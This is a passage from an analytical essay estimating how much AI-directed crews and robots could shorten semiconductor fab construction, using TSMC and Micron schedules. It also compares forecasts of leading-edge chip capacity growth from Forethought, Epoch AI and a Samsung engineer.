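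But most of the latest delay comes after construction starts. Micron's old schedule ran from the last quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2028, and the new one runs from the second quarter of 2026 to the third quarter of 2030, according to CNYBJ. The start moved back by about six months, while the planned building time grew from about 30 months to 51.

County executive Ryan McMahon blamed longer construction cycles and labour shortages for this, Construction Dive reports. He may be right, but Micron also moved $1.2 billion of federal support from New York to its second new fab in Boise, Idaho, which should produce memory sooner. Because Micron has put Boise first, it has less reason to pay for night shifts in New York.

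None of the companies in the table blamed delays on late tools, but McKinsey reports that too many projects have waited for electrical, plumbing and ventilation systems, even after ordering them well in advance. Labour is therefore only one of several causes of delay in the United States, though an important one, especially during tool installation.

### Planning, design and prefabrication

The easiest place to use AI on a fab project is in the office. McKinsey recommends "generative scheduling", in which software models the site and compares thousands of possible sequences of work. If a delivery is late, managers can use the software to work out which crews to move and how that would affect the opening date. McKinsey gives no results for generative scheduling. The only measured saving it reports, the eight weeks mentioned earlier, came from tracking the work better, which needn't involve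 AI.

Exyte's virtual commissioning also lets planners simulate different schedules, but again without a reported time saving.

AI could probably save more time on permits. In New York, the public had about six weeks in 2023 to comment on what the review of Micron's project should cover. Micron then had to prepare a draft study of everything from traffic to wildlife, and the county approved the final version two years later. AI could write and check such a study much faster. But people still have to drill soil samples and survey animals, some of which are only there in certain seasons, and officials have to make the decision.

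Prefabrication lets a factory assemble sections of pipework, or even parts of a cleanroom, while crews on the site are still laying foundations. It also moves work away from the site, where space limits the number of workers. In the earlier example, a fab needs 35 million hours of work and the site has room for 5,000 workers on a single shift. Moving 30% of the work to factories would cut the time on site from 35 months to about 25, provided that the crews never had to wait for parts.

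McKinsey says that chipmakers in Southeast Asia already build fabs from large sections made in factories, but that the method hasn't become common for American fabs. The owner has to commit to it early, then manage several small factories and the transport between them. The sections also have to fit when they arrive, which is hard if the owner is still changing its choice of tools. AI could help by redrawing the plans quickly and checking every connection before a factory makes it. Robots can also work more easily in factories than on building sites, because the work is brought to them.

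### Directing and teaching people

McKinsey found that construction workers spend about 30% of their time on important and effective work, compared with about 60% in manufacturing. They spend much of the rest waiting for materials or instructions, or for another crew to finish.

An AI that tracked every crew and delivery could cut some of this waiting. It could send electricians to a different floor before they ran out of work, show them each connection through a headset and check the result with a camera. If productive time rose from 30% to 45%, the same crews would finish in two thirds of the time. McKinsey recommends such digital tools, including augmented reality, but gives no example of a fab where they raised productive time.

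AI direction might help most where TSMC had trouble. An AI with records of earlier fabs could give an Arizona crew the details that Taiwanese crews already know from practice, and one expert in Taiwan could supervise several crews through their cameras. This would let a good electrician who had never seen a fab do more of the work without waiting for someone who had, though it wouldn't turn a beginner into a master electrician.

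AI tutors could speed up technicians' courses too, as the Samsung engineer expects. The classroom part is the easiest to shorten, since trainees still need practice on real equipment. Fab managers who are short of tools won't want to lend them for lessons.

### Robots in working fabs

Robots have done more in running fabs than the AI foreman has on building sites, although much of the news about them concerns plans:

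| Robot | What it has done | What its owner or user plans |
|---|---|---|
| Dextro, a mobile arm from Lam Research | Maintains etchers in several fabs, with a technician in control | Work on more types of tool |
| Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics | Over 90,000 inspections at GlobalFoundries in Singapore | More than twice as many routine inspections |
| Atlas, a humanoid from Boston Dynamics | Nothing in a chip fab yet | Tests at GlobalFoundries from early 2027 |
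| STMicroelectronics' humanoid | Loaded a wafer carrier into a tool in a video | More than 100 robots in older fabs |
| HMND 01, a wheeled humanoid | Moved 60 containers an hour in a Siemens electronics factory | – |

Dextro does the most skilled work of these robots. It fits replaceable parts more than twice as accurately as a person, tightens the bolts that seal vacuum chambers and cleans residue off chamber walls. Technicians get about 5% of those bolts wrong, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lam Research unveils Dextro, a maintenance robot for fabs*. These are the maker's claims from 2024, when Dextro worked only on certain Lam etchers.

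Spot has the longest record. The Korea Times' *Boston Dynamics takes Atlas into chip factories in partnership with GlobalFoundries* (2026) reports that two of the robots have walked nearly 900 kilometres since April and completed 99% of their missions. They work in the sub-fab, the floor of pumps and pipes under the cleanroom, and average roughly 200 inspections each per day. According to International Business Times' *Robot Dog Spot Logs 90,000 Inspections as Boston Dynamics Expands GlobalFoundries Deal*, GlobalFoundries transferred 875 routine inspections to them in two weeks, so the robots are quick to set up. But they only find faults, and a technician still has to fix them.

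The humanoids are much further behind. In the Siemens trial, the robot picked up and placed containers correctly a little over 90% of the time (Verdict's *Siemens trials Nvidia-powered humanoid robot for factory logistics*), and moving boxes is far simpler than connecting a gas pipe. Suppose a tool has 50 connections, the average for a typical fab, and a robot gets each one right 90% of the time. It would connect the whole tool without a mistake about once in 200 attempts. With 99% accuracy per connection, it would succeed about 60% of the time, and with 99.99%, more than 99% of the time.

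A factory floor is also flat and stays the same from day to day, unlike a building site. Exyte expects robotic equipment to ease the shortage of builders, but doesn't give an example.

### The case against humanoid robots

The Samsung engineer thinks that even good humanoid robots would add little to chip production, for three main reasons.

Fabs already have overhead hoists, which move wafers more reliably and cleanly than a robot with hands could. STMicroelectronics' plans support this, because the company wants humanoids for fabs it designed decades ago, before such transport was normal. Tom's Hardware's *STMicro to deploy humanoid robots to its legacy fabs in Europe* notes that modern fabs use specialized equipment for the same job.

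The engineer also points out that mistakes are very expensive. A robot that confused two similar seals could ruin a tool's output, so a fab would want months of tests before letting one near a $300 million scanner. Even perfect robots might raise production by less than 1%, since they would only remove the small losses from human error.

Finally, a company with too few technicians can train more in weeks or months, which is faster than building millions of robots.

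The first argument is convincing for moving wafers but weaker for maintenance. Dextro is a specialized machine, as the engineer would predict, but it also shows how narrow such machines are. A fab has thousands of tools of many kinds, and designing a separate repair robot for each kind would take a long time. A robot that could use ordinary hand tools would make that unnecessary.

The cost of errors is a good reason to expect slow adoption, but people make errors too. A technician who made a mistake on 5% of bolts would tighten 50 in a row correctly only about 8% of the time. Fabs cope because people check the work and redo what is wrong, and robots could do the same. Once one robot has passed its tests, the maker can copy its software to all the others, while each new technician has to learn the job separately.

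The estimate of less than 1% covers errors in a fab that is already running. It leaves out faster repairs, which would shorten queues, and construction, which needs much more labour. Entry-level technicians can be trained in weeks, but electricians and welders need longer. The engineer lists physical construction work among the things AI can't speed up without robots, so capable robots ought to matter more in construction than in the finished fab.

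### TSMC's Arizona schedule, recalculated

TSMC's first Arizona fab is a good test because its main dates are public. TSMC finished the building in mid-2022 and began moving in tools that December, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to Send More Taiwanese Workers to U.S*. TSMC gave a quarter for the start of volume production, so the table uses the middle month, November 2024.

| Stage | Dates | Months | What sets the pace |
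|---|---|---|---|
| Before construction | May 2020 to April 2021 | 11 | Permission and design |
| Building | April 2021 to June 2022 | 14 | Labour (12), physical latency (2) |
| Cleanroom and utilities | June to December 2022 | 6 | Labour (5), physical latency (1) |
| Installing and qualifying tools | December 2022 to April 2024 | 16 | Labour (12), physical latency (4) |
| Trial wafers | April to November 2024 | 7 | Physical latency |

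The splits in the last column and the date when trial wafers began are assumptions. Seven months allows for two consecutive runs of about three and a half months each. The physical latency in the earlier stages is the time needed to cure concrete, clean the air and test tools. Some of the six months before the first tools may also have been spent waiting for deliveries.

Deliveries otherwise run alongside the building work. The calculation assumes that the owner orders its EUV scanners on the day it announces the fab and gets them 24 months later, within the current wait of 15 to 26 months. Each scanner then needs four months of work before trial wafers can start, about as long as Rapidus needed to make its first test exposures.

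The two scenarios rest on these further assumptions:

- AI saves two months before construction, by preparing designs and permit applications sooner. Officials take as long as before.
- AI-directed crews spend 45% of their time productively instead of 30%, so manual work takes two thirds as long.
- Capable robots are available in any number and work around the clock, so manual work takes a quarter as long.
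- Neither scenario shortens physical latency or scanner deliveries.
- The owner wants the fab as soon as possible, and everything else arrives on time.

| Stage | Actual months | AI-directed crews | Capable robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before construction | 11 | 9 | 9 |
| Building | 14 | 10 | 5 |
| Cleanroom and utilities | 6 | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Installing and qualifying tools | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Extra wait for scanners | 0 | 0 | 4.7 |
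| Trial wafers | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Total | 54 | 42 | 35 |

Robots would speed up the building work enough to move the critical path to scanner delivery. At the actual pace of building, a scanner could arrive as late as month 43 without delaying the trial wafers. That deadline moves up to month 31 with AI-directed crews and month 19 with robots. The scanner actually arrives in month 24, so the robots would finish nearly everything else and then have to wait for it.

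Manual work took 29 months in the original schedule. Once robots cut that to less than 12, faster robots wouldn't help, because the fab would still have to wait for its scanners. Even if robots did all the manual work instantly, the fab would take 35 months. If the owner had ordered the scanners at least five months before announcing the fab, the robots would bring the total down to 30 months.

How long AI-directed crews would take to build a fab depends mostly on how much waiting the AI can remove. If it raised productive time from 30% to only 35%, the fab would take 48 months. If it raised productive time to the 60% typical of manufacturing, the fab would take about 37 months, almost as fast as with robots.

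Getting permission to build can affect the schedule more than any of this. Micron's review in New York took 29 months. If TSMC had needed that long before construction, its fab would have taken 72 months at the actual pace and about 50 with robots. The scanners would then have been ready more than a year before the fab needed them. Micron's fab also can't run until the county has expanded a wastewater treatment plant and laid new pipes to it, so using robots only on the fab site might not be enough to open the fab sooner.

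## How fast could chip output grow with advanced AI?

Advanced AI would probably increase the world's leading-edge fab capacity by only about a tenth in its first three years, because a fab started on the first day would barely be finished by then. Forecasts for later years range from growth slightly faster than today's to capacity doubling at least once a year. In the meantime, the output of AI chips can grow faster than fab capacity if designs improve and wafers now used for phones and PCs are used for AI chips instead.

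### Three feedback loops

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes three ways AI could help make better AI. Forethought, an Oxford research institute that studies the effects of AI, calls its own figures very rough.

| Loop | What AI does | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Possible gain before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improves algorithms and training data | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | A trillion times |
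| Chip technology | Does the research of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | Months to change the fabs, and many months to make the chips | 65% | A million times |
| Chip production | Builds and runs fabs with robots, and supplies their materials | Years to build new fabs | 80% | 100,000 times, using energy available on Earth |

The gains are in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for how efficiently the software uses it. The chances apply if each loop runs without help from the others and people don't hold it back, for example through regulation.

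The 2008 argument about researchers who run on their own chips was about the chip technology loop, which contains both short and long delays. A fab can often start making a new Nvidia design straight away, but a better EUV scanner has to be built and installed before a fab can use it.

Forethought expects AI to automate software research first, because it happens entirely on computers and AI companies have all the data they need. Chip research would come next, and chip production last, because it requires advanced robots.

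### Why the slowest loop might accelerate

The loop with the longest delays also has the best chance of accelerating. This is possible because acceleration only requires each doubling to take less time than the one before, so the first doubling can be slow.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, use r, the number of times output doubles when total inputs double. In their example, 200 units of input produce 20 units of output, and the owner reinvests a tenth of the output. That adds two units of input, so inputs grow by 1%. Once there are 400 units of input, 1% growth takes four units, so output has to reach 40. Growth therefore stays at 1% if output exactly doubles (r = 1) and speeds up if output more than doubles (r > 1).

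Robots that can do all the work of building robots and factories should have an r of at least 1, since twice as many robots can build twice as much. They can also make more chips to run more AI researchers, and any improvements those researchers make to the robots push r above 1.

Today's economy lacks this loop because business owners can reinvest profits in factories but can't manufacture workers. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* points out that doubling the size of a factory doesn't double its output if the number of workers stays the same.

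For software, Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.2 for r, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, so software progress might or might not accelerate. They estimate that r is about 4 for chip technology, based on past progress. But they are less confident about chip technology than about production, because some experts think today's technology is approaching its limits.

Even if r is above 1, the acceleration can be slow. If r is 1.2 and the first doubling takes two years, each later doubling takes 13% less time than the one before. Ten doublings, which would multiply capacity about a thousandfold, would then take 11.6 years, compared with 20 if the doubling time stayed constant.

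One objection to the 80% estimate is that raw materials might become harder to extract as production grows, so that doubling the robots would less than double output. Davidson and colleagues reply that innovation has more than made up for scarcity in the past. They accept that materials will run out eventually, but think output can grow a lot first.

Another objection is that the slowest part of the supply chain could hold back the rest. A fab needs EUV scanners, whose parts are made by special machines that also have to be built. Forethought replies that the faster parts will be automated first and that the resulting progress will speed up the slower ones. It also argues that the slower parts often contribute little to progress. This second reply works for research, where Nvidia can improve its designs without waiting for new materials, but not for production, because a fab can't finish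 a wafer until it has every kind of tool the process requires.

Robots might also remain unable to do some of the tasks, or governments might not allow them to. If people still had to do 5% of the work, the number of skilled workers would limit growth however many robots there were. 80,000 Hours replies that most arguments against explosive growth are really arguments that robots able to do all the work won't exist. This describes the disagreement fairly but doesn't settle it, since today's robots are far from being able to build a fab.

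### Robots that build robots

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) estimates how fast physical production could grow, in three stages:

| Stage | Estimated growth |
|---|---|
| AI directs human workers | A one-time increase of about 10 times |
| Robots replace human workers | The number of robots first doubles in about a year |
| Very small machines build things from atoms up | Doublings could eventually take days or weeks |

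The tenfold increase in the first stage combines three guesses: that workers become twice as productive, that better organisation makes companies three times as productive, and that twice as many people do manual work because AI has taken over office jobs.

This is an estimate for the whole economy. Leading-edge fabs would probably gain less, because the threefold increase comes from comparing average companies with the best ones, and TSMC is already the best at what it does. Extra manual workers would help build fabs, but most couldn't make mirrors for lithography scanners without years of practice.

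For the second stage, Forethought estimates the doubling time in two ways. One starts from American manufacturing, which uses buildings and machines worth about twice what it produces in a year. If all of that production went into new buildings and machines, they would double in about two years. Good management by AI could make this two to four times as fast, reducing the doubling time to a year or less.

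The other method is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, and twice as fast as an average worker, would do $240,000 worth of work a year. At a cost of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But the robots would also need new factories, and building those in a few weeks would be extremely expensive. Forethought therefore raises the estimate to between one and two years, then lowers it to about a year because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's cost.

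Both estimates are uncertain, and one passage in the appendix gives "a few years" instead of one year. The last doubling in the number of robots took six years, but solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled in about two years when demand was high.

The number of robots could also grow faster than the number of fabs. 80,000 Hours suggests that the world's car factories, which make about 90 million cars a year, could be converted to make at least 100 million human-sized robots a year. No comparable industry could switch to making EUV scanners. Robots would therefore be plentiful long before the fabs they were helping to build had all their tools.

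Growth would then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Based on how costs have fallen in other industries, Forethought expects the number of robots to double one to five times before its growth rate doubles. If it takes three doublings, as it does for the economy as a whole, the number of robots would grow eightfold in up to three years, then eightfold again in half that time.

The limit of days or weeks is based on how fast animal populations can double, which is days for fruit flies and about six weeks for rats. These examples show that physics allows complicated things to copy themselves quickly, but they are weak evidence about chip production. Forethought itself notes that a fruit fly's brain can't run different programs the way a computer chip can.

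80,000 Hours also describes a much slower forecast by the research group Epoch AI. If a general-purpose robot cost less than $10,000, a standard economic model would predict that the total output of goods and services would grow by about 30% a year, doubling every 2.6 years. That would be extraordinary for an economy, but slower than leading chipmakers are already expanding some of their processes.

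### A much lower estimate

The Samsung engineer cited earlier estimated that an AI able to do all office work at ten times human speed would raise annual growth in leading-edge capacity from 14% to 16.8–18.2% over the next two to three years, even if capable humanoid robots were also available.

If capacity grows 14% a year, a fab making 100 wafers would make 148 after three years. If AI raised growth to 16.8% or 18.2% a year, it would make 159 or 165, which is 8–11% more.

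The engineer is 70–80% confident about which bottlenecks matter, but calls the size of the increase a guess. The range comes from raising the 14% growth rate by between a fifth and almost a third, not from calculating how much time each improvement would save.

The 14% comes from the trade group SEMI, which forecast in 2025 that capacity for processes of 7 nm and below would rise from 850,000 wafers a month in 2024 to 1.4 million in 2028. Since then, TSMC has greatly expanded its plans. According to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*, TSMC built or converted nine fab phases a year in 2025 and 2026, up from an average of four before. It plans to increase capacity for N2 and the closely related A16 by 70% a year through 2028.

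Growth in TSMC's 3 nm capacity is less clear. Tom's Hardware reports growth of 25% a year between 2022 and 2027 for 3 nm and 5 nm combined, while The Tribune's *TSMC projects 70% annual growth in 2nm capacity through 2028* gives the same figure for 3 nm alone.

These figures look much higher than 14%, but new processes start from a small base. 정 (2026), in *TSMC, AI 수요에 첨단 반도체 증산⋯美·日 생산도 확대*, cites Taiwanese press reports that allow a rough check:

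- TSMC's 3 nm capacity was 120,000 to 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and should reach 180,000 by the end of 2026, an increase of 50,000 to 60,000.
- Its 2 nm capacity should reach 90,000 by the end of 2026. Most of this is new, since production only began in late 2025.
- Together, this adds up to 150,000 wafers a month, minus any 5 nm capacity lost when TSMC converted tools to 3 nm.
- SEMI's forecast implies about 970,000 wafers a month worldwide at the end of 2025, so growth of 14% in 2026 would require another 136,000.

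TSMC alone might therefore provide nearly all of the forecast growth in 2026, and Samsung and Intel could add more. The 14% figure still looks reasonable, though perhaps a little low.

For all chips, the engineer used a baseline of 7% growth a year, which now looks slightly high. SEMI's *World Fab Forecast* (2026) projects that total capacity will grow by 5% in 2026 and 6% in 2027. Equipment spending is rising much faster, by 29% and then 14%, partly because newer processes need more tools for each wafer.

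Chipmakers don't seem to be preparing for an explosion in output either. In April, SEMI (2026) forecast that spending on equipment for 300 mm fabs would rise by only 3% in 2028 and 11% in 2029.

The engineer's estimate may be too low because an AI that earned enough money to pay for more fabs could raise growth by more than its engineering work would. If the world starts with 1.1 million leading-edge wafers a month, 8–11% more capacity after three years means an extra 120,000 to 190,000 wafers a month, or five to eight fab phases of 25,000 each. TSMC has already gone from four phases a year to nine, which over three years would add 15 more than at the old rate. The comparison is rough, since some of these phases are conversions or make older kinds of chips, but it suggests that a company's willingness to spend can matter more than how fast its engineers think.

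### What a building delay does to growth

A simple model shows how much the time needed to build a fab limits growth. Suppose each unit of capacity pays for one new unit every year, and each new unit takes D years to build. The fabs that open today depend on how much capacity existed D years ago. If capacity grows at a steady rate g, then

g = e^(−gD).

The rate g compounds continuously, so capacity grows by e^g − 1 over a year.

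| Time to build (D) | Growth per year | Time for capacity to double |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 42% | 2.0 years |
| 2 years | 53% | 1.6 years |
| 1 year | 76% | 1.2 years |
| None | 172% | 0.7 years |

Taking three years to build each fab would slow growth a great deal, but capacity would still grow about a thousandfold in 20 years.

The chip industry invests much less than in this model. If each unit pays for b new units a year, the formula becomes g = b × e^(−gD). With growth of 14% a year and a two-year delay, b is about 0.17, so the industry would have to build about six times as much, relative to its size, to grow 53% a year.

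At today's level of investment, growth would rise only from 14% to 18.6% if fabs took no time to build. The higher figure is close to the top of the engineer's range, although the engineer didn't calculate it this way.

The delay in bringing new fabs online matters much more when growth is fast. If robots made the industry so productive that each unit of capacity could fund ten more a year, capacity would double every 25 days with no delay, but every seven and a half months with a two-year delay. Shortening the delay to one year would cut the doubling time to less than five months.

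In the model, the industry can always buy enough tools. ASML plans to increase scanner production by 30% a year, which would not sustain 53% annual growth in capacity unless each scanner also printed many more wafers.

The delay could also change as the industry grows. Forethought expects AI to invent quicker ways to build fabs, which would reduce D. But larger projects tend to take longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that every tenfold increase in computing capacity adds about a year to the lead time. On current trends, an AI company would have a trillion dollars' worth of computing equipment by about 2030, but longer lead times would delay this to about 2035.

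### How far do the forecasts conflict?

Much of the difference between Forethought's estimate and the engineer's comes from the periods they cover. The engineer's estimate is for the first two or three years after AI can do office work. Forethought's one-year doublings begin only after robots have replaced human labour throughout the economy.

The recalculated schedule for TSMC's first Arizona fab is 42 months with AI-directed crews and 35 months with capable robots. In the first three years, AI could therefore speed up work on fabs already under construction and improve existing ones, but new projects would add almost nothing to chip output.

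The table starts with 100 units of capacity and compares three paths. The last one follows the engineer's highest estimate for three years, then grows as in the model with a two-year delay.

| | After 3 years | After 6 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% a year | 148 | 219 | 371 |
| 18.2% a year | 165 | 273 | 532 |
| 18.2% for 3 years, then 53% | 165 | 593 | 3,260 |

The last two paths are identical for the first three years, but by the tenth year one has six times the capacity of the other. So the engineer could be right about the first few years even if Forethought is right about the long run.

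In one scenario that Forethought considers plausible, better software and chip research aren't enough to make AI progress accelerate, so acceleration depends on new fabs and robots. Because of long delays, progress stays at about its 2020–2024 pace at first and speeds up later.

In a faster scenario, AI software improves at least a millionfold within months. The improved AI then shortens the delays in chip research and production before either loop starts. This scenario conflicts with the engineer's estimate because it requires physical work to speed up almost at once.

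Forethought thinks robots would eventually remove labour as a limit on production, while the engineer expects little from them and doubts capable humanoids will arrive within ten years.

The engineer says one reason to reconsider would be ASML increasing its output from about 65 EUV scanners a year to more than 200 within two years. ASML's current plans are well short of that.

80,000 Hours describes a similar split among people who study AI takeoff. One group expects software to improve so fast that an intelligence explosion takes three to 12 months. The other expects chips and robots to matter more and the changes to take five to 20 years. Fab construction matters much more in the second case, because a software-driven intelligence explosion would be largely over before a new fab could open.

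### More computing from existing fabs

AI chips can become more plentiful or more powerful without new fabs. The AI computing power that fabs produce depends on the number of wafers they process, the share used for AI, the number of working chips on each wafer, and the performance of each chip.

According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. If leading-edge capacity grew by 14% a year over the same period, everything else must have contributed a factor of about 2.2 a year.

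Much of that came from using a larger share of wafers for AI. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC expects to ship 11 times as many wafers for AI accelerators in 2026 as in 2022, or 82% growth a year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that the four largest American designers of AI chips used only about 11% of leading-edge logic wafers in 2024 and 2025. They could therefore get more wafers by outbidding makers of phone and computer chips, without waiting for new fabs.

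Growth from shifting wafers to AI chips is running out on the newest processes. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* reports a SemiAnalysis forecast that AI's share of TSMC's N3 wafers will rise from just under 60% in 2026 to 86% in 2027. After that, taking all the remaining wafers would increase AI's N3 supply by only another 16%.

SemiAnalysis calculates that redirecting a quarter of the N3 wafers used for smartphones could produce about 700,000 of Nvidia's Rubin processors or 1.5 million of Google's TPU v7 chips. Cyprus Mail's *AI bottlenecks set to continue until 2027, Omdia says* (2026) reports that phone and PC makers would face delays, higher prices or a move to older processes.

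The leading AI companies can also take computing power from other users. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* says OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their computing power faster than the world has. Within a few years, though, they may use such a large share that their computing power can't grow much faster than total chip production. Epoch AI thinks speeding up production enough to continue the current trend would require dramatic economic changes, since companies already spend nearly $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure.

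Improvements in chip design face no such limit in the near future. Forethought estimates that chip technology could improve about a hundredfold within the current paradigm, and about a millionfold before reaching a basic physical limit on energy efficiency.

Epoch AI reports, for example, that shipments of Google's Broadcom-supplied TPU chips rose by 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, while their total computing power doubled. The average chip was therefore about 21% more powerful. Over a year, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times, while raw computing power grew 2.6 times. The difference came from better memory and faster connections between chips.

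If AI designers doubled the useful computing power of each wafer, it would have the same benefit as doubling the number of wafers, which takes more than five years at 14% growth a year. The first improved chips could be ready four to seven months after the design was finished, because the fab already exists. Replacing all the wafers made with the old design would take longer, but far less time than doubling the number of fabs.

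AI can also help fabs make more wafers with the tools they have. TSMC uses it to schedule work, adjust tool settings and decide when to clean the tools' processing chambers. Tom's Hardware reports that AI has also cut more than 20% from the time needed to approve new tools for production. TSMC hasn't said how many more wafers it makes as a result.

Converting older fabs gives a clearer gain. N3 uses 85–90% of the same tools as N5, so TSMC can switch some N5 capacity to N3 without a new building. TrendForce reports that TSMC can also share work between N7, N5 and N3 when one is short of tools. Total wafer output may not rise, but more wafers can be used for the latest AI chips.

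Memory is the main limit on all these gains. The four designers bought nearly all the world's high-bandwidth memory in the second half of 2025, so they can't get much more by outbidding others. Memory makers could switch production from ordinary DRAM, but high-bandwidth memory uses about three times as much wafer capacity for the same amount of storage, and the next generation may use nearly four times as much. Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Until new memory fabs open, a chip design that needs less memory for the same work may be worth more than one that only calculates faster.
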